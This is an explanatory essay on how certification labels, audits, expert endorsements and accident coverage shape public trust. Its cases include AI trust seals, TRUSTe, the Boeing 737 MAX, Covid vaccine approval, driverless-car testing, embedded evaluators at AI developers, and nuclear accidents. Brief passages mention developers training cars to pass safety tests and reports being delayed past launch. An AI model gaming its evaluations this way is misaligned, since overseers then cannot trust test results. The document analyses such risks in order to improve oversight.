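In one experiment, 644 participants used an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. According to a summary in OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a certificate raised trust before people used the system, but afterward the system's reliability mattered most. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it had a certificate.

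Some experiments find that seals have no effect on trust. In the online study *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), seals generally left trust in AI systems unchanged, but trust rose among people who trusted the institution issuing the seal. Earlier research described in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) suggests another possible explanation, which is that a label increases trust in a system that seems fairly untrustworthy but not in one that already seems trustworthy enough.

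People may also want assurance about something the label does not cover. Only 55% of the people Scharowski and colleagues surveyed agreed that the Swiss label addressed their concerns. Some interviewees wanted to know how often an AI was right, and some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 interviewees thought "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected.

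### Who issues the label

In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people said a responsible authority and their own experience would most raise their trust in AI. In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch compared four possible certifying authorities by randomly assigning one to each of 404 people in the UK. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they would approve of that authority certifying AI for eight purposes, including reading medical scans and setting insurance prices.

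| Certifier | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself, against an industry standard | 4.17 |

Average approval was 4.63 for the two non-profit certifiers and 4.18 for the two for-profit ones. The government scored significantly higher than either for-profit certifier, even though Blösser and Weihrauch had chosen the UK partly because its people had little trust in their government. No other difference between individual certifiers was statistically significant.

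The small gap at the bottom of the table is more worrying, because it means people approved of a company checking itself about as much as a commercial auditor checking it. They may have thought that an auditor paid by the company is no more independent than the company's own staff. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest another explanation, that participants did not understand the difference. If so, a developer could save the cost of an outside audit and lose little public approval.

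### Graded labels

Most labels are either present or absent, so they can lower trust in a system only by being missing. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) tested labels with three levels of data security and privacy on 102 people, using imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Trust rose with the level on the label, and people said they would pay more for a higher level. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) found the same pattern in 100 new participants with a traffic-light label for overall trustworthiness. Advertising slogans did not affect trust.

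A red light reduced trust, which is an advantage of graded labels if the grades are accurate. In both studies, however, Pfeuffer invented the products and showed every participant all three levels, so participants could easily guess the purpose of the experiment. In the 2026 study, she assigned the colours at random.

In both studies, people treated a product without a label much like one with the middle grade. If display were voluntary, a company with a red light could therefore gain trust by leaving the label off. Fully rational buyers would infer that a missing label probably means a grade below green, since any company with a green light would display it. Pfeuffer's participants did not reason this way, so a graded label would work better if every product had to carry one.

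In the third study by de Almeida and colleagues, people who had rated a labelled system gave an unlabelled one an average of 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 from people who had not seen a label. The penalty for lacking a label is fair if the developer applied and failed, but not if it could not afford to apply.

### Seals that attracted untrustworthy websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified privacy practices. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Benjamin Edelman compared certified sites with others in a sample of more than 500,000 popular websites. He judged them using SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. He found that 5.4% of certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. In *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and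 Search Results*, Edelman (2011) found that the gap remained large among complex commercial sites.

The odds of being untrustworthy were therefore about 2.2 times as high for sites with the seal as for sites without it. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less if it had the seal.

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the least trustworthy companies are the keenest to obtain a certificate. A well-known shop gains little from a seal, but an unknown site that wants people's personal details may gain a lot. Whether a seal is good or bad news depends on both who applies and who passes:

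likelihood ratio of a seal = (how many times likelier untrustworthy sites are to apply) × (how many times likelier untrustworthy applicants are to pass)

If untrustworthy sites are three times as likely as trustworthy ones to apply for certification and half as likely to pass, they are 1.5 times as likely to be certified. The seal is then evidence against a site, even though the certifier has rejected many bad applicants.

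TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both sets of figures could be correct. Of every 100 applicants, 88 would pass, and about five of those would be untrustworthy by Edelman's measure. Even if the 12 that failed were all untrustworthy too, the certified sites would still be riskier as a group than the rest of the web.

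A better defence is that TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor applied different standards. A site can be honest about how it uses personal data and still distribute unwanted software. But a visitor who sees the word "trust" on a seal is unlikely to know which of these the certifier checked. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe was a non-profit, the type of certifier that Blösser and Weihrauch's participants preferred. But as eWEEK pointed out, its income came from the companies it certified. Edelman (2006) adds that certifiers with this business model earn money for each certificate they issue and nothing for turning an applicant away. A non-profit funded this way therefore still has a financial incentive to approve applicants.

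### The Boeing 737 MAX

Adverse selection disappears when the law requires every company to apply for certification, as it does for airliners. The certificate's value then depends on the quality of the inspection. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing staff did much of this work for the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017.

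The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. An international panel of regulators later found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete system. MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

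The FAA has good reasons to delegate. A manufacturer's engineers know the design best, and the agency could not easily hire enough specialists to repeat their work. American airlines also had an excellent safety record in the decade before the crashes, while the FAA was delegating widely. However, delegation gives the manufacturer influence over what the regulator learns, which matters most when a design changes late.

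Before the two 737 MAX crashes, other countries' regulators had largely accepted the FAA's findings on American aircraft. But China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and the European Union's regulator did so a day later, both before the FAA acted on 13 March. The European regulator then reviewed the redesigned aircraft itself and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not fly passengers on it again until January 2023, although tension between the Chinese and American governments may have contributed to the delay. The European regulator also said it would examine American designs more independently in future.

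Other regulators responded sensibly by relying less on the FAA. If dozens of countries accept a certificate based on the same inspection, their approvals are closer to one judgement than to dozens, and the same error can pass through all of them. Separate reviews cost more and take longer, but they give a regulator some chance of catching what another missed.

### Full approval of a Covid vaccine

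The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine for emergency use in December 2020 and fully approved it on 23 August 2021. The vaccine did not change, so any effect on uptake would have come from the approval itself or from what it allowed other organisations to do.

Polls beforehand suggested the effect could be large. In June 2021, KFF, a health research organisation, found that 31% of unvaccinated adults said full approval would make them more likely to get vaccinated. But about two-thirds of all adults thought the vaccines already had full approval or were unsure. KFF suggested that many people who mentioned approval were expressing a general worry about safety.

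There was no lasting surge in first doses after the approval. In KFF's September poll, about 15% of adults vaccinated since the start of June said full approval was a major reason they got the vaccine, far fewer than cited the Delta variant. That figure probably understates the effect of approval, because many of these people got their first dose before the approval.

Approval also led some organisations to require vaccination. The day after approval, the US defence secretary ordered the armed forces to vaccinate all service members. Soldiers who got vaccinated under orders may have trusted the vaccine no more than before. A rise in vaccinations after approval could therefore reflect reassurance, new mandates or fear of the Delta variant, and national totals are not enough to tell these causes apart.

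A small effect on trust may also have been reasonable. By August 2021, Americans had received about 200 million doses of this vaccine. The FDA's review added longer follow-up of the trials and closer inspection of manufacturing, but people who already knew the vaccine's record had little left to learn, and those who distrusted the FDA had no more reason to believe its second decision than its first.

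### A driving test for driverless cars

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that nobody yet runs a systematic, independent test of how driverless cars behave in traffic. Existing crash-test programmes check how well a vehicle protects people or whether a feature such as emergency braking works. Standards for automated vehicles mostly address hardware and software faults, so a car could satisfy both the programmes and the standards and still linger in another driver's blind spot.

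Liu and colleagues propose a two-part test. One part, like a human driving test, puts the car through known situations, such as another vehicle cutting in, at several levels of difficulty. The other puts the car in simulated traffic to estimate how often it would crash. Neither part requires the developer to reveal how its software works.

The simulation has to overcome the rarity of crashes, and it does so with a method called importance sampling. Suppose that in real traffic another vehicle cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the car crashes in one of every 1,000 such cases. That is one crash in 10 million miles, so testers would need about 100 million ordinary miles to see ten. If the simulator makes these events 1,000 times as common, they will see about ten crashes in 100,000 miles. They then count each one as a thousandth of a crash:

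(10 × 0.001) ÷ 100,000 = 1 crash in 10 million miles

The method gives the right rate without requiring the full distance of driving. Such a test could estimate the risk from a software update before anyone rides in the updated car, whereas a safety record can only do so afterwards. However, the estimate is only as realistic as the simulated traffic. If the simulated drivers never do something that real drivers do, the test can't show how the car responds to it, however many samples are run.

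Developers could also train their cars to pass the test. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping the exact test situations secret and changing them often. They would be more independent if they bought or borrowed ordinary cars from the fleet, so that a developer could not prepare a special one.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Scharowski and colleagues note that outside auditors of AI often lack access to a company's internal processes, and that companies seldom publish the results of internal audits. Two leading AI developers have tried to combine the strengths of internal and external audits by bringing in outsiders.

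Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. It compared these staff to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

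In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations that test or study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Both arrangements are audits rather than certification, because outside evaluators report findings instead of issuing a pass or fail against a fixed standard. A favourable report covers only what the evaluators examined, so readers need to know the agreed scope as well as the conclusion.

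An evaluator can depend on a developer for more than payment. METR has taken no payment from AI companies for past evaluations, but it has relied on them for access to their models. The comparison with bank examiners is weakest on this point, because an AI company that invites evaluators voluntarily can decline to invite them again. American banks pay fees that help fund some of their supervisors, but they cannot turn examiners away, and the supervisors can order them to change their practices.

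The evaluators' main power is to publish their findings. They cannot block a release the way the local board in Slovic's study could shut down a nuclear plant, but a critical report might lead customers or a regulator to act.

When auditors have the right to publish criticism, readers can also learn from a lack of criticism. The auditor in the earlier example finds a serious fault in 60% of unsafe systems and reports one in 5% of safe systems. If readers know that any such finding would be published before launch, the lack of one has a likelihood ratio of 0.42. If the developer can get two-thirds of critical reports delayed until after launch, the ratio rises to 0.81, and the lack of a finding is much less reassuring. Evaluators could limit this loss by announcing when each report is due, so that readers would notice if one was late.

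## Assurance from experts

Experts often vouch for a system without auditing it. A professor tells a journalist that a vaccine is safe, a medical association announces that nearly all its members agree, or a manufacturer's chief scientist defends her own product. Such assurances can change what people do. In a Czech experiment, people who learned how many doctors trusted Covid vaccines were more likely to get vaccinated, and the difference remained eight months later. The experiment reported a real consensus among doctors, but leading AI researchers disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so an AI developer could not honestly claim a similar consensus about that risk.

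### One expert, most experts and the developer

An endorsement from one expert is easy to obtain because some qualified expert holds the minority view on almost any question. It is also hard to interpret, since readers rarely know how many others declined before this one agreed. A report of what most experts think avoids this problem if its compilers ask all the experts, or a fair sample of them, and publish every answer.

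A developer's assurance that its product is safe is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, even though the developer knows the product best. The developer of a dangerous product would usually say the same, either to protect its sales or because it had not noticed the danger. A developer's warning deserves more attention, since most companies have little reason to exaggerate their products' faults. AI may be a partial exception, because warning of enormous dangers is also a way to advertise enormous capabilities.

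### When deferring makes sense

Deferring to experts is reasonable when they know more than the person deferring, formed their views independently of one another, and would say so if they thought otherwise. If experts each study a product alone, and call a safe product safe 80% of the time and an unsafe one safe 40% of the time, then one endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or 0.5. The table shows how much different endorsements should change the estimate of a reader who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the product is unsafe.

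| What lies behind the endorsement | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the product is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, picked at random | 0.5 | 11% |
| Five experts who each studied the product | 0.03 | 0.8% |
| Five experts who all relied on one colleague's study | 0.5 | 11% |
| Five experts who each studied it, but half of any doubters would have endorsed it anyway | 0.28 | 6.6% |
| One favourable expert, found by asking ten | 0.99 | 19.9% |

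Five experts who repeat a colleague's conclusion add no evidence for it. Agreement is also weaker evidence when experts hide their doubts to protect a job or a grant. If half the doubters would do this, unanimous support from five experts leaves about eight times as much risk as it would if they all spoke freely.

A layperson cannot check these conditions directly, but she can look for signs of them. Experts who work for different employers are more likely to have reached their own conclusions, and experts who have criticised similar products before would probably do so again. She can also see whether the experts follow their own advice.

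### Whom people trust about risk

Eiser and White ran two postal surveys in which people rated their trust in various sources from 0 to 6. One was about the possible health risks of mobile phones and the other about building on brownfield sites, which industry once used and may have contaminated. In both, people had high trust in scientists and medics and lower trust in business and government, especially national government. Friends and family also scored well, even though people in the mobile phone survey thought they knew more about the risks than their peers did.

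Newer figures from France, which separate trust from perceived competence, show a similar ranking. *Baromètre 2025 La perception des risques par les Français* (Lutun, 2025) presents an annual survey of how the French perceive risks, conducted online with 2,135 adults in November 2024. It reports how many considered each of 21 groups and organisations technically competent on nuclear power, and how many trusted each as a source of information.

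| Source | Competent | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| CNRS, the national research organisation | 75% | 69% |
| ASN, the nuclear safety authority at the time | 71% | 63% |
| Doctors | 55% | 52% |
| EDF, which runs the nuclear plants | 61% | 50% |
| Consumer associations | 36% | 38% |
| Environmental groups | 34% | 32% |
| The government | 29% | 21% |
| Journalists | 20% | 20% |
| Politicians | 16% | 13% |

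Of the 21 sources, EDF had the widest gap between perceived competence and trust. It was considered competent by more respondents than doctors were, but trusted by slightly fewer. Respondents apparently wanted more than knowledge from a source. When asked for the two main qualities of a scientific expert, 51% chose honesty in scientific work, 45% technical competence and 41% independent judgement.

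The survey also contains an example of trust in a role. 62% of respondents said they trusted the ASNR, a new regulator that had no record to judge because it would not replace ASN and a research institute until January 2025. The question explained the merger, so people may have relied on the reputation of the two older bodies or on a general belief that regulators tell the truth.

An outside company collected the answers, but the ASNR published the results, which include answers about the ASNR itself. Lutun also warns that switching from face-to-face interviews to online questionnaires considerably changed the answers about trust, so comparisons with the years before 2021 are unreliable.

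### Whether people lean on trust when they know little

In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) proposed that trust in the authorities determines how risky a hazard seems only when people lack knowledge of it. Someone who knows nothing about pesticides, for example, can't easily judge how dangerous they are, but she can rely on her trust in the people who regulate them. If the proposal is right, trust and perceived risk should be closely linked among people who feel ignorant about a hazard and unrelated among those who feel informed. Ratings of 25 hazards by 91 participants fitted this pattern.

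A much larger, preregistered replication did not find this pattern. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) asked 1,070 people about 33 hazards, including the original 25. People who trusted the authorities more did see less risk, but this link was slightly stronger among people who felt well informed (standardised coefficient −0.18) than among those who felt poorly informed (−0.15). The difference is statistically significant but so small that, in practice, trust mattered about equally however much people thought they knew.

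Pauer and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been a false positive from a small sample, or that the internet has since made people less dependent on authorities. Results varied widely between hazards. Asteroid impacts, for example, fitted the original theory, while bicycles showed the opposite. In further analyses that they had not planned in detail, the link between trust and perceived risk was slightly stronger among people who felt they had less control over a hazard. That might explain why people rely on trust, but it needs to be tested separately.

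Both studies measured how much people thought they knew, which people can overestimate. The studies also can't show whether trust lowers perceived risk or whether people trust the authorities more when a hazard seems mild. When authorities warn of a hazard, trust in them can raise perceived risk. Siegrist (2019), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, acknowledges that researchers have often questioned the importance of trust, and adds that the form of trust people rely on also matters.

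Pauer and colleagues mention AI as an example of a risk complex enough to make people rely on experts, but their replication has no result for AI because it was not among their 33 hazards. A little evidence comes from the same French survey, in which 43% of respondents trusted the authorities to protect them from the risks of AI, according to a press release (ASNR, 2025). That equals the figure for nuclear power plants, which have had specialist inspectors for decades, and exceeds the average of 32% across all the risks in the survey. But only 18% thought AI carried a high risk of death, one of the lowest figures for any risk. Some respondents may have said they trusted the authorities on AI because they saw little danger in it.

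### Telling people what doctors think

In February 2021, researchers surveyed Czech doctors about Covid vaccines through the national medical chamber, which every doctor must join. Of the 9,650 who replied, 89% trusted the approved vaccines, 9% did not know and 2% did not trust them. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues then asked 2,101 adults, chosen to resemble the Czech population, to guess the share of doctors who trusted the vaccines (*Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2022). The average guess was 61%, the most common was 50%, and almost nine in ten guessed too low.

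Bartoš and colleagues suspect that news coverage caused part of this error. A programme that interviews one doctor in favour of a vaccine and one against it makes doctors seem evenly divided when most of them agree.

On 15 March 2021, the researchers showed a random half of the 2,101 adults three charts of the doctors' answers. The charts covered whether doctors trusted the vaccines, wanted to be vaccinated themselves and would recommend vaccination to patients. The other half saw nothing about the survey. The researchers then questioned both groups 11 more times by the end of November.

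In July, when every adult could easily get a vaccine, the vaccination rate was 3.5 to 4.4 percentage points higher in the group that had seen the charts, depending on the statistical adjustments. Since 70–75% of the other group had been vaccinated, the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by about one in seven. The gap stayed roughly the same through November. The share of people willing to have a booster was also about four points higher in the group that had seen the charts.

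The size of the effect is uncertain, since the p-value reported for the lower estimate implies a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 6.6 points. False claims of vaccination probably do not explain the effect, because Bartoš and colleagues checked people's answers against a separate company's survey and official vaccination certificates.

The charts seem to have worked by correcting people who had underestimated doctors' support for the vaccine. The effect was concentrated in this group, and there was no consistent effect among people who had overestimated support, though Bartoš and colleagues call this comparison tentative. The message was also accurate. Only 24% of the doctors contacted had replied, so enthusiasts might have been over-represented, but 88% of Czech doctors later got vaccinated, although no law required it. A doctor's choice to get vaccinated is also better evidence than a recommendation.

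It is still puzzling that, two weeks after seeing the charts, people's estimates of how many doctors trusted the vaccines were only five points higher than the other group's, although the average guess had been 28 points too low. Many people must have forgotten or disbelieved the figure. Perhaps a minority changed their minds a great deal, or perhaps the charts reassured people in a way that the question about doctors' trust did not measure.

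Two experiments in Poland were less encouraging. Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception*, told people that 97% of medical scientists considered Covid vaccines safe, while a comparison group read a similar sentence about brushing teeth. In the first experiment, the message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by more than nine points, and most of the rise remained a week later. But neither experiment found a reliable change in attitudes to the vaccines, and the second found none in people's intentions to get vaccinated. In a separate survey, people who thought scientists agreed were much more favourable to the vaccines. The experiments suggest this is partly because people who like a vaccine assume scientists like it too.

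The Czech and Polish results may be compatible. Most people in the Czech study saw the charts before they had to decide about vaccination. By the first Polish experiment, in December 2021, vaccines had been freely available for months and many unvaccinated people had already decided against them. The Polish experiments were also smaller and could easily have missed an effect of four points. The Polish message gave only a percentage, whereas the Czech charts came from a named professional body that had surveyed its members. In the first Polish experiment, 134 of 754 participants rated the message as hardly credible, and the researchers excluded them. The evidence that consensus messages change behaviour therefore comes mainly from one good experiment, carried out at a favourable time.

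Visible disagreement among experts reduces trust. For *Determinants of COVID-19 vaccine fatigue*, Stamm, Partheymüller and colleagues (2023) showed 6,357 people in Austria and Italy fictional news reports with randomly varied details. People in both countries trusted the vaccine less when the reports described experts as divided. Among people who had already had three doses, disagreement among physicians lowered the stated likelihood of having another by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A celebrity recommending vaccination rather than opposing it raised that likelihood by 0.17 points. Because the two effects were similar in size, this group's deference did not depend only on expertise.

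### Nuclear power in France and the United States

People can trust the experts responsible for a technology and still consider it very dangerous. Slovic, Flynn and colleagues (2000), in *Nuclear power and the public*, compared opinion in France, which gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, and the United States, which gets less than a fifth. They found that the French saw at least as much risk in nuclear power as Americans did, but had more trust in the scientists, companies and officials responsible for the plants and were more willing to leave decisions to them. The French also saw a greater need for nuclear power.

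In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic argues that conflict over risk in America is a side effect of its participatory democracy, not a result of public ignorance. American courts and hearings set experts against one another in public, while French decisions were more centralised. Citizens who never see experts argue may trust them more without having better reason to, and they miss useful information when the disagreement is real.

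Comparing two countries cannot isolate the effect of trust, because they differ in too many other ways. France, for instance, has little oil or gas of its own, and French respondents to the 2024 survey most often chose energy independence as the main argument for nuclear power.

The combination of trust and fear has lasted. According to ASNR, 64% of the French agreed in 2024 that their nuclear plants take every precaution to ensure a very high level of safety, the highest share since the question was first asked in 2007. Yet respondents chose nuclear plants more often than any other industrial activity as the most likely source of a serious accident, and 93% did not entirely rule out an accident on the scale of Fukushima. Stronger inspections were a priority for 77%. Experts who have the public's trust can therefore discuss a serious danger without first persuading people that it is small.

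### When AI researchers disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed such fears. A company or a campaigner can therefore quote a prizewinner on either side, and readers will learn almost nothing about the risk from the quotation.

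Counting opinions, as the Czech researchers did, is more informative. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more, depending on the question's wording. Most invited researchers did not reply, and the field has changed a great deal since.

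A developer could accurately report that the typical researcher thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, while a critic could accurately report that more than a third of researchers see at least a 10% chance of one. Either statement would mislead readers on its own. An honest report would give the full range of answers and how common each was, along with the exact question, the date and the response rate. An average is a poor substitute for the full set of answers. If half of a group says 1% and the other half says 19%, the average is 10%, which nobody in the group believes.

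A panel's verdict can be a reason for more suspicion even when most of its members consider a system safe. The imaginary experts in the earlier table call a safe product safe 80% of the time, so a panel of five should usually produce four or five endorsements. If only three endorse it, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus safe is (0.4³ × 0.6²) ÷ (0.8³ × 0.2²), or 1.125, and the reader's suspicion that it is unsafe should rise from 20% to 22%.

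The conditions for deferring to experts are also harder to meet for catastrophic AI risk than for vaccines. Doctors could consult trials with tens of thousands of participants, but nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes, and people who are good at building neural networks may not be good at predicting what societies will do with them. Many AI researchers work for companies that profit from AI, and many have read the same few arguments. A survey could reveal some of these problems by reporting company employees' answers separately from those of independent researchers, and by letting everyone answer anonymously.

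Researchers who disagree about the risk of extinction may still agree on narrower questions, such as whether outsiders got past a particular model's safeguards during a test. A developer can report that agreement without presenting it as agreement about the larger risk. If the developer also explains what the researchers disagree about, such as whether future systems will pursue goals that nobody gave them, readers can see which new evidence would favour one side.

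In the French survey, 79% agreed that authorities should be sure of scientific advice before informing the public, and 80% agreed that it is right to take every precaution when experts have only doubts. A government that followed both principles would have to take precautions without explaining why. A later section covers how people react when experts admit uncertainty.

Accurate figures on AI researchers' views should lower trust in AI among people who assumed that experts were all confident, and raise it among people who assumed they were all alarmed. A developer can find out which mistake is more common by asking people to guess the figures before seeing them, as Bartoš and colleagues did.

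## Accidents and news coverage

Accidents usually turn some people against a technology, but in many countries much of the lost support has returned within a year or two. Support tends to stay low longer where an accident affected people directly or where many people were still undecided. How far support falls depends partly on news coverage and partly on what people learn about the company or agency responsible.

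### One death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No self-driving car had killed a pedestrian before. The accident, the news coverage and investigators' later findings about Uber were three separate pieces of evidence.

The accident alone was strong evidence because Uber's test cars had driven only about 3 million miles. At the national death rate of the time, ordinary drivers would have had a 3.3% chance of killing anyone over that distance. A fleet ten times as deadly would have had a 29% chance, so a death was about nine times as likely if Uber's cars were that dangerous. Waymo's fleet now drives 50 million miles in three months. Over that distance, at least one death would be only about 2.5 times as likely for a fleet ten times as deadly, because even a fleet as safe as ordinary drivers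 would often have one.

Early coverage made Uber look better than it deserved. Police released a dark video in which Herzberg seems to appear suddenly, and the local police chief said the crash would have been hard to avoid. Other people then filmed the same road at night and found it much better lit than it looked in the police video.

Federal investigators reported that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had cut the number of staff in each car from two to one. The employee in this car had been watching a video on her phone. These findings showed far more about how Uber managed safety than the death did, but most came out long after the headlines. Later evidence can also show whether a company was honest, as it did when regulators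 learned what Cruise had left out about a 2023 crash (see the section on what convinces regulators).

### How concern spreads

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes have enormous social consequences. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory, in which each transmitter strengthens some parts of a message and weakens others before passing it on. Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which released so little radioactivity that they thought it unlikely to kill anyone.

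People take an event such as an accident, a leak or a report of pollution as a signal of what else might happen. A train wreck that kills many passengers may cause little alarm because everyone understands trains, whereas a small reactor accident suggests that nobody fully understands or controls reactors and that worse may follow. Events can also shape how people judge managers. When officials resign for reasons of conscience, for example, the public may conclude that their colleagues are hiding something.

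Scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends pass on information about a risk, and each can change it. Kasperson and colleagues expected concern to grow with the volume of information, the amount of dispute among experts, the drama of the story and the images it evokes. Three Mile Island produced dramatic reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days. A high volume of coverage may raise concern even when the coverage is balanced, because repeated stories keep the danger in people's minds and remind them of earlier failures.

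People then interpret the news through mental shortcuts and group loyalties, and they may start to avoid a place or product altogether. Their response has secondary effects on sales, insurance, regulation and politics, which can reach organisations that had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25%. Other people notice these effects, which can start the cycle again.

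The same process can also weaken a signal. Kasperson and colleagues call this attenuation, and their examples include smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon gas in homes.

### Whether there is a correct level of concern

Kasperson and colleagues write that there is no "true" risk to contrast with a socially distorted one, although the word "amplification" suggests that a risk has a correct level, which journalists and campaigners then exaggerate. Their examples still use expert judgment as a baseline. Indifference to radon counts as attenuation only because experts consider radon dangerous, and Kasperson and colleagues warn that such indifference can lead people to underestimate a hazard. A commentator for the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research organisation, raises the related problem that amplification could mean either that people hear more about a risk or that the risk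 itself grows.

After the Three Mile Island accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although Kasperson and colleagues describe shutdown and restart as the riskiest phases of operation. Renn's *Public responses to Chernobyl* describes reports that, after the 1986 accident, abortions increased in Austria and Italy, and people in Poland, West Germany and Denmark took large overdoses of potassium iodide. These reactions were often riskier than the radiation.

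A claim that a reaction to an accident was excessive needs a stated baseline. If the baseline is the number of deaths, almost any reaction to Three Mile Island was too strong. A strong reaction is easier to defend if the baseline is how much the accident should have changed people's minds, because the operators misread their instruments, and operators may do so again with worse results. The likelihood ratio provides this second baseline when someone can estimate it.

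The model is also hard to prove wrong, because it can label a strong reaction amplification and a weak one attenuation only after the reaction has happened. For this reason, *The social amplification of risk framework*, a 2022 review, calls it a conceptual framework and not a theory. Parts of it can still be tested, including the claim about the volume of coverage. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes research by Frewer, Miles and Marsh in which people saw more risk and less benefit in genetically modified food when coverage increased. Their sense of risk seemed to fade as coverage declined, but they still saw less benefit at least a year after the first reports, an effect that a poll about danger alone would have missed.

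### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material across much of Europe. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Renn collected polls from around the time of Chernobyl, and the polling network WIN-Gallup International surveyed people in 47 countries a few weeks after Fukushima.

| Accident | Group and opinion | Before | Soon after |
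|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | West Germans in favour of their country's nuclear programme | 52% (1982) | 29% |
| Chernobyl | British people in favour of more nuclear power | 34% (March 1986) | 18% (May 1986) |
| Chernobyl | Americans opposed to nuclear power | 44% | 49% |
| Fukushima | People in 47 countries in favour of nuclear power | 57% | 49% |
| Fukushima | Japanese people in favour of nuclear power | 62% | 39% |

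The British figures for Chernobyl are the most convincing because the polls were only two months apart. The West German baseline was four years old, so some of that fall may have happened before the accident. WIN-Gallup interviewed people only after Fukushima and relied on their memory of their earlier views.

Eiser, Spears and Webley sent out a survey in Britain before Chernobyl and repeated it afterwards. Respondents had become only modestly more opposed to nuclear power, and their earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones. Poortinga (2014), a summary of research on nuclear accidents, notes that people who had supported nuclear power were less likely to change their minds.

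A modest shift in opinion is consistent with a 16-point fall in the British polls. If many people are nearly undecided between wanting more reactors and wanting no more, a small change in each person's view can produce a large change in the poll result. People who return two questionnaires about nuclear power may also have firmer opinions than most, so their views may have shifted less.

The change lasted longer in some countries than in others. A year after Chernobyl, support in West Germany had recovered by nearly ten points, less than half of what it had lost. After Three Mile Island, opinion in West Germany, France, Britain and most of Scandinavia returned to its earlier level within a year. Americans stayed more critical, as did people in Spain and Italy, where many had been undecided. Renn suggests that forming an opinion works like an inoculation, because supporters can dismiss an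 accident as an exception, while undecided people may use it to choose a side.

After Fukushima, support for nuclear power similarly recovered faster in Britain than in Japan. In Britain, support for new reactors fell from a little under half to just over a third, then returned to about half by the end of 2011. In Japan, where the accident drove more than 100,000 people from their homes, polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* first found a majority in favour of restarting reactors in 2023.

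Support for a technology can recover after an accident without people trusting it again. Renn attributes some of West Germany's rebound after Three Mile Island to the Iranian crisis of 1979, which made oil less secure. In a March 2013 survey of 961 people, published by the British energy research centre UKERC, more respondents said they would support nuclear power if it helped to tackle climate change and improve energy security.

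People can also keep trusting the authorities while they turn against the technology. Renn describes a West German study of 1,965 people in which about 60% found the federal government's information on Chernobyl at least partly trustworthy. Only 15% were convinced that the fallout would harm their own health, yet more than 70% favoured banning nuclear power or at least freezing it.

Some policies adopted after an accident outlast the public opinion that led to them. Germany closed eight reactors in 2011 after Fukushima and set a date for closing the rest. By the time the last three closed in April 2023, during an energy crisis, 59% of Germans in a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought the decision was wrong.

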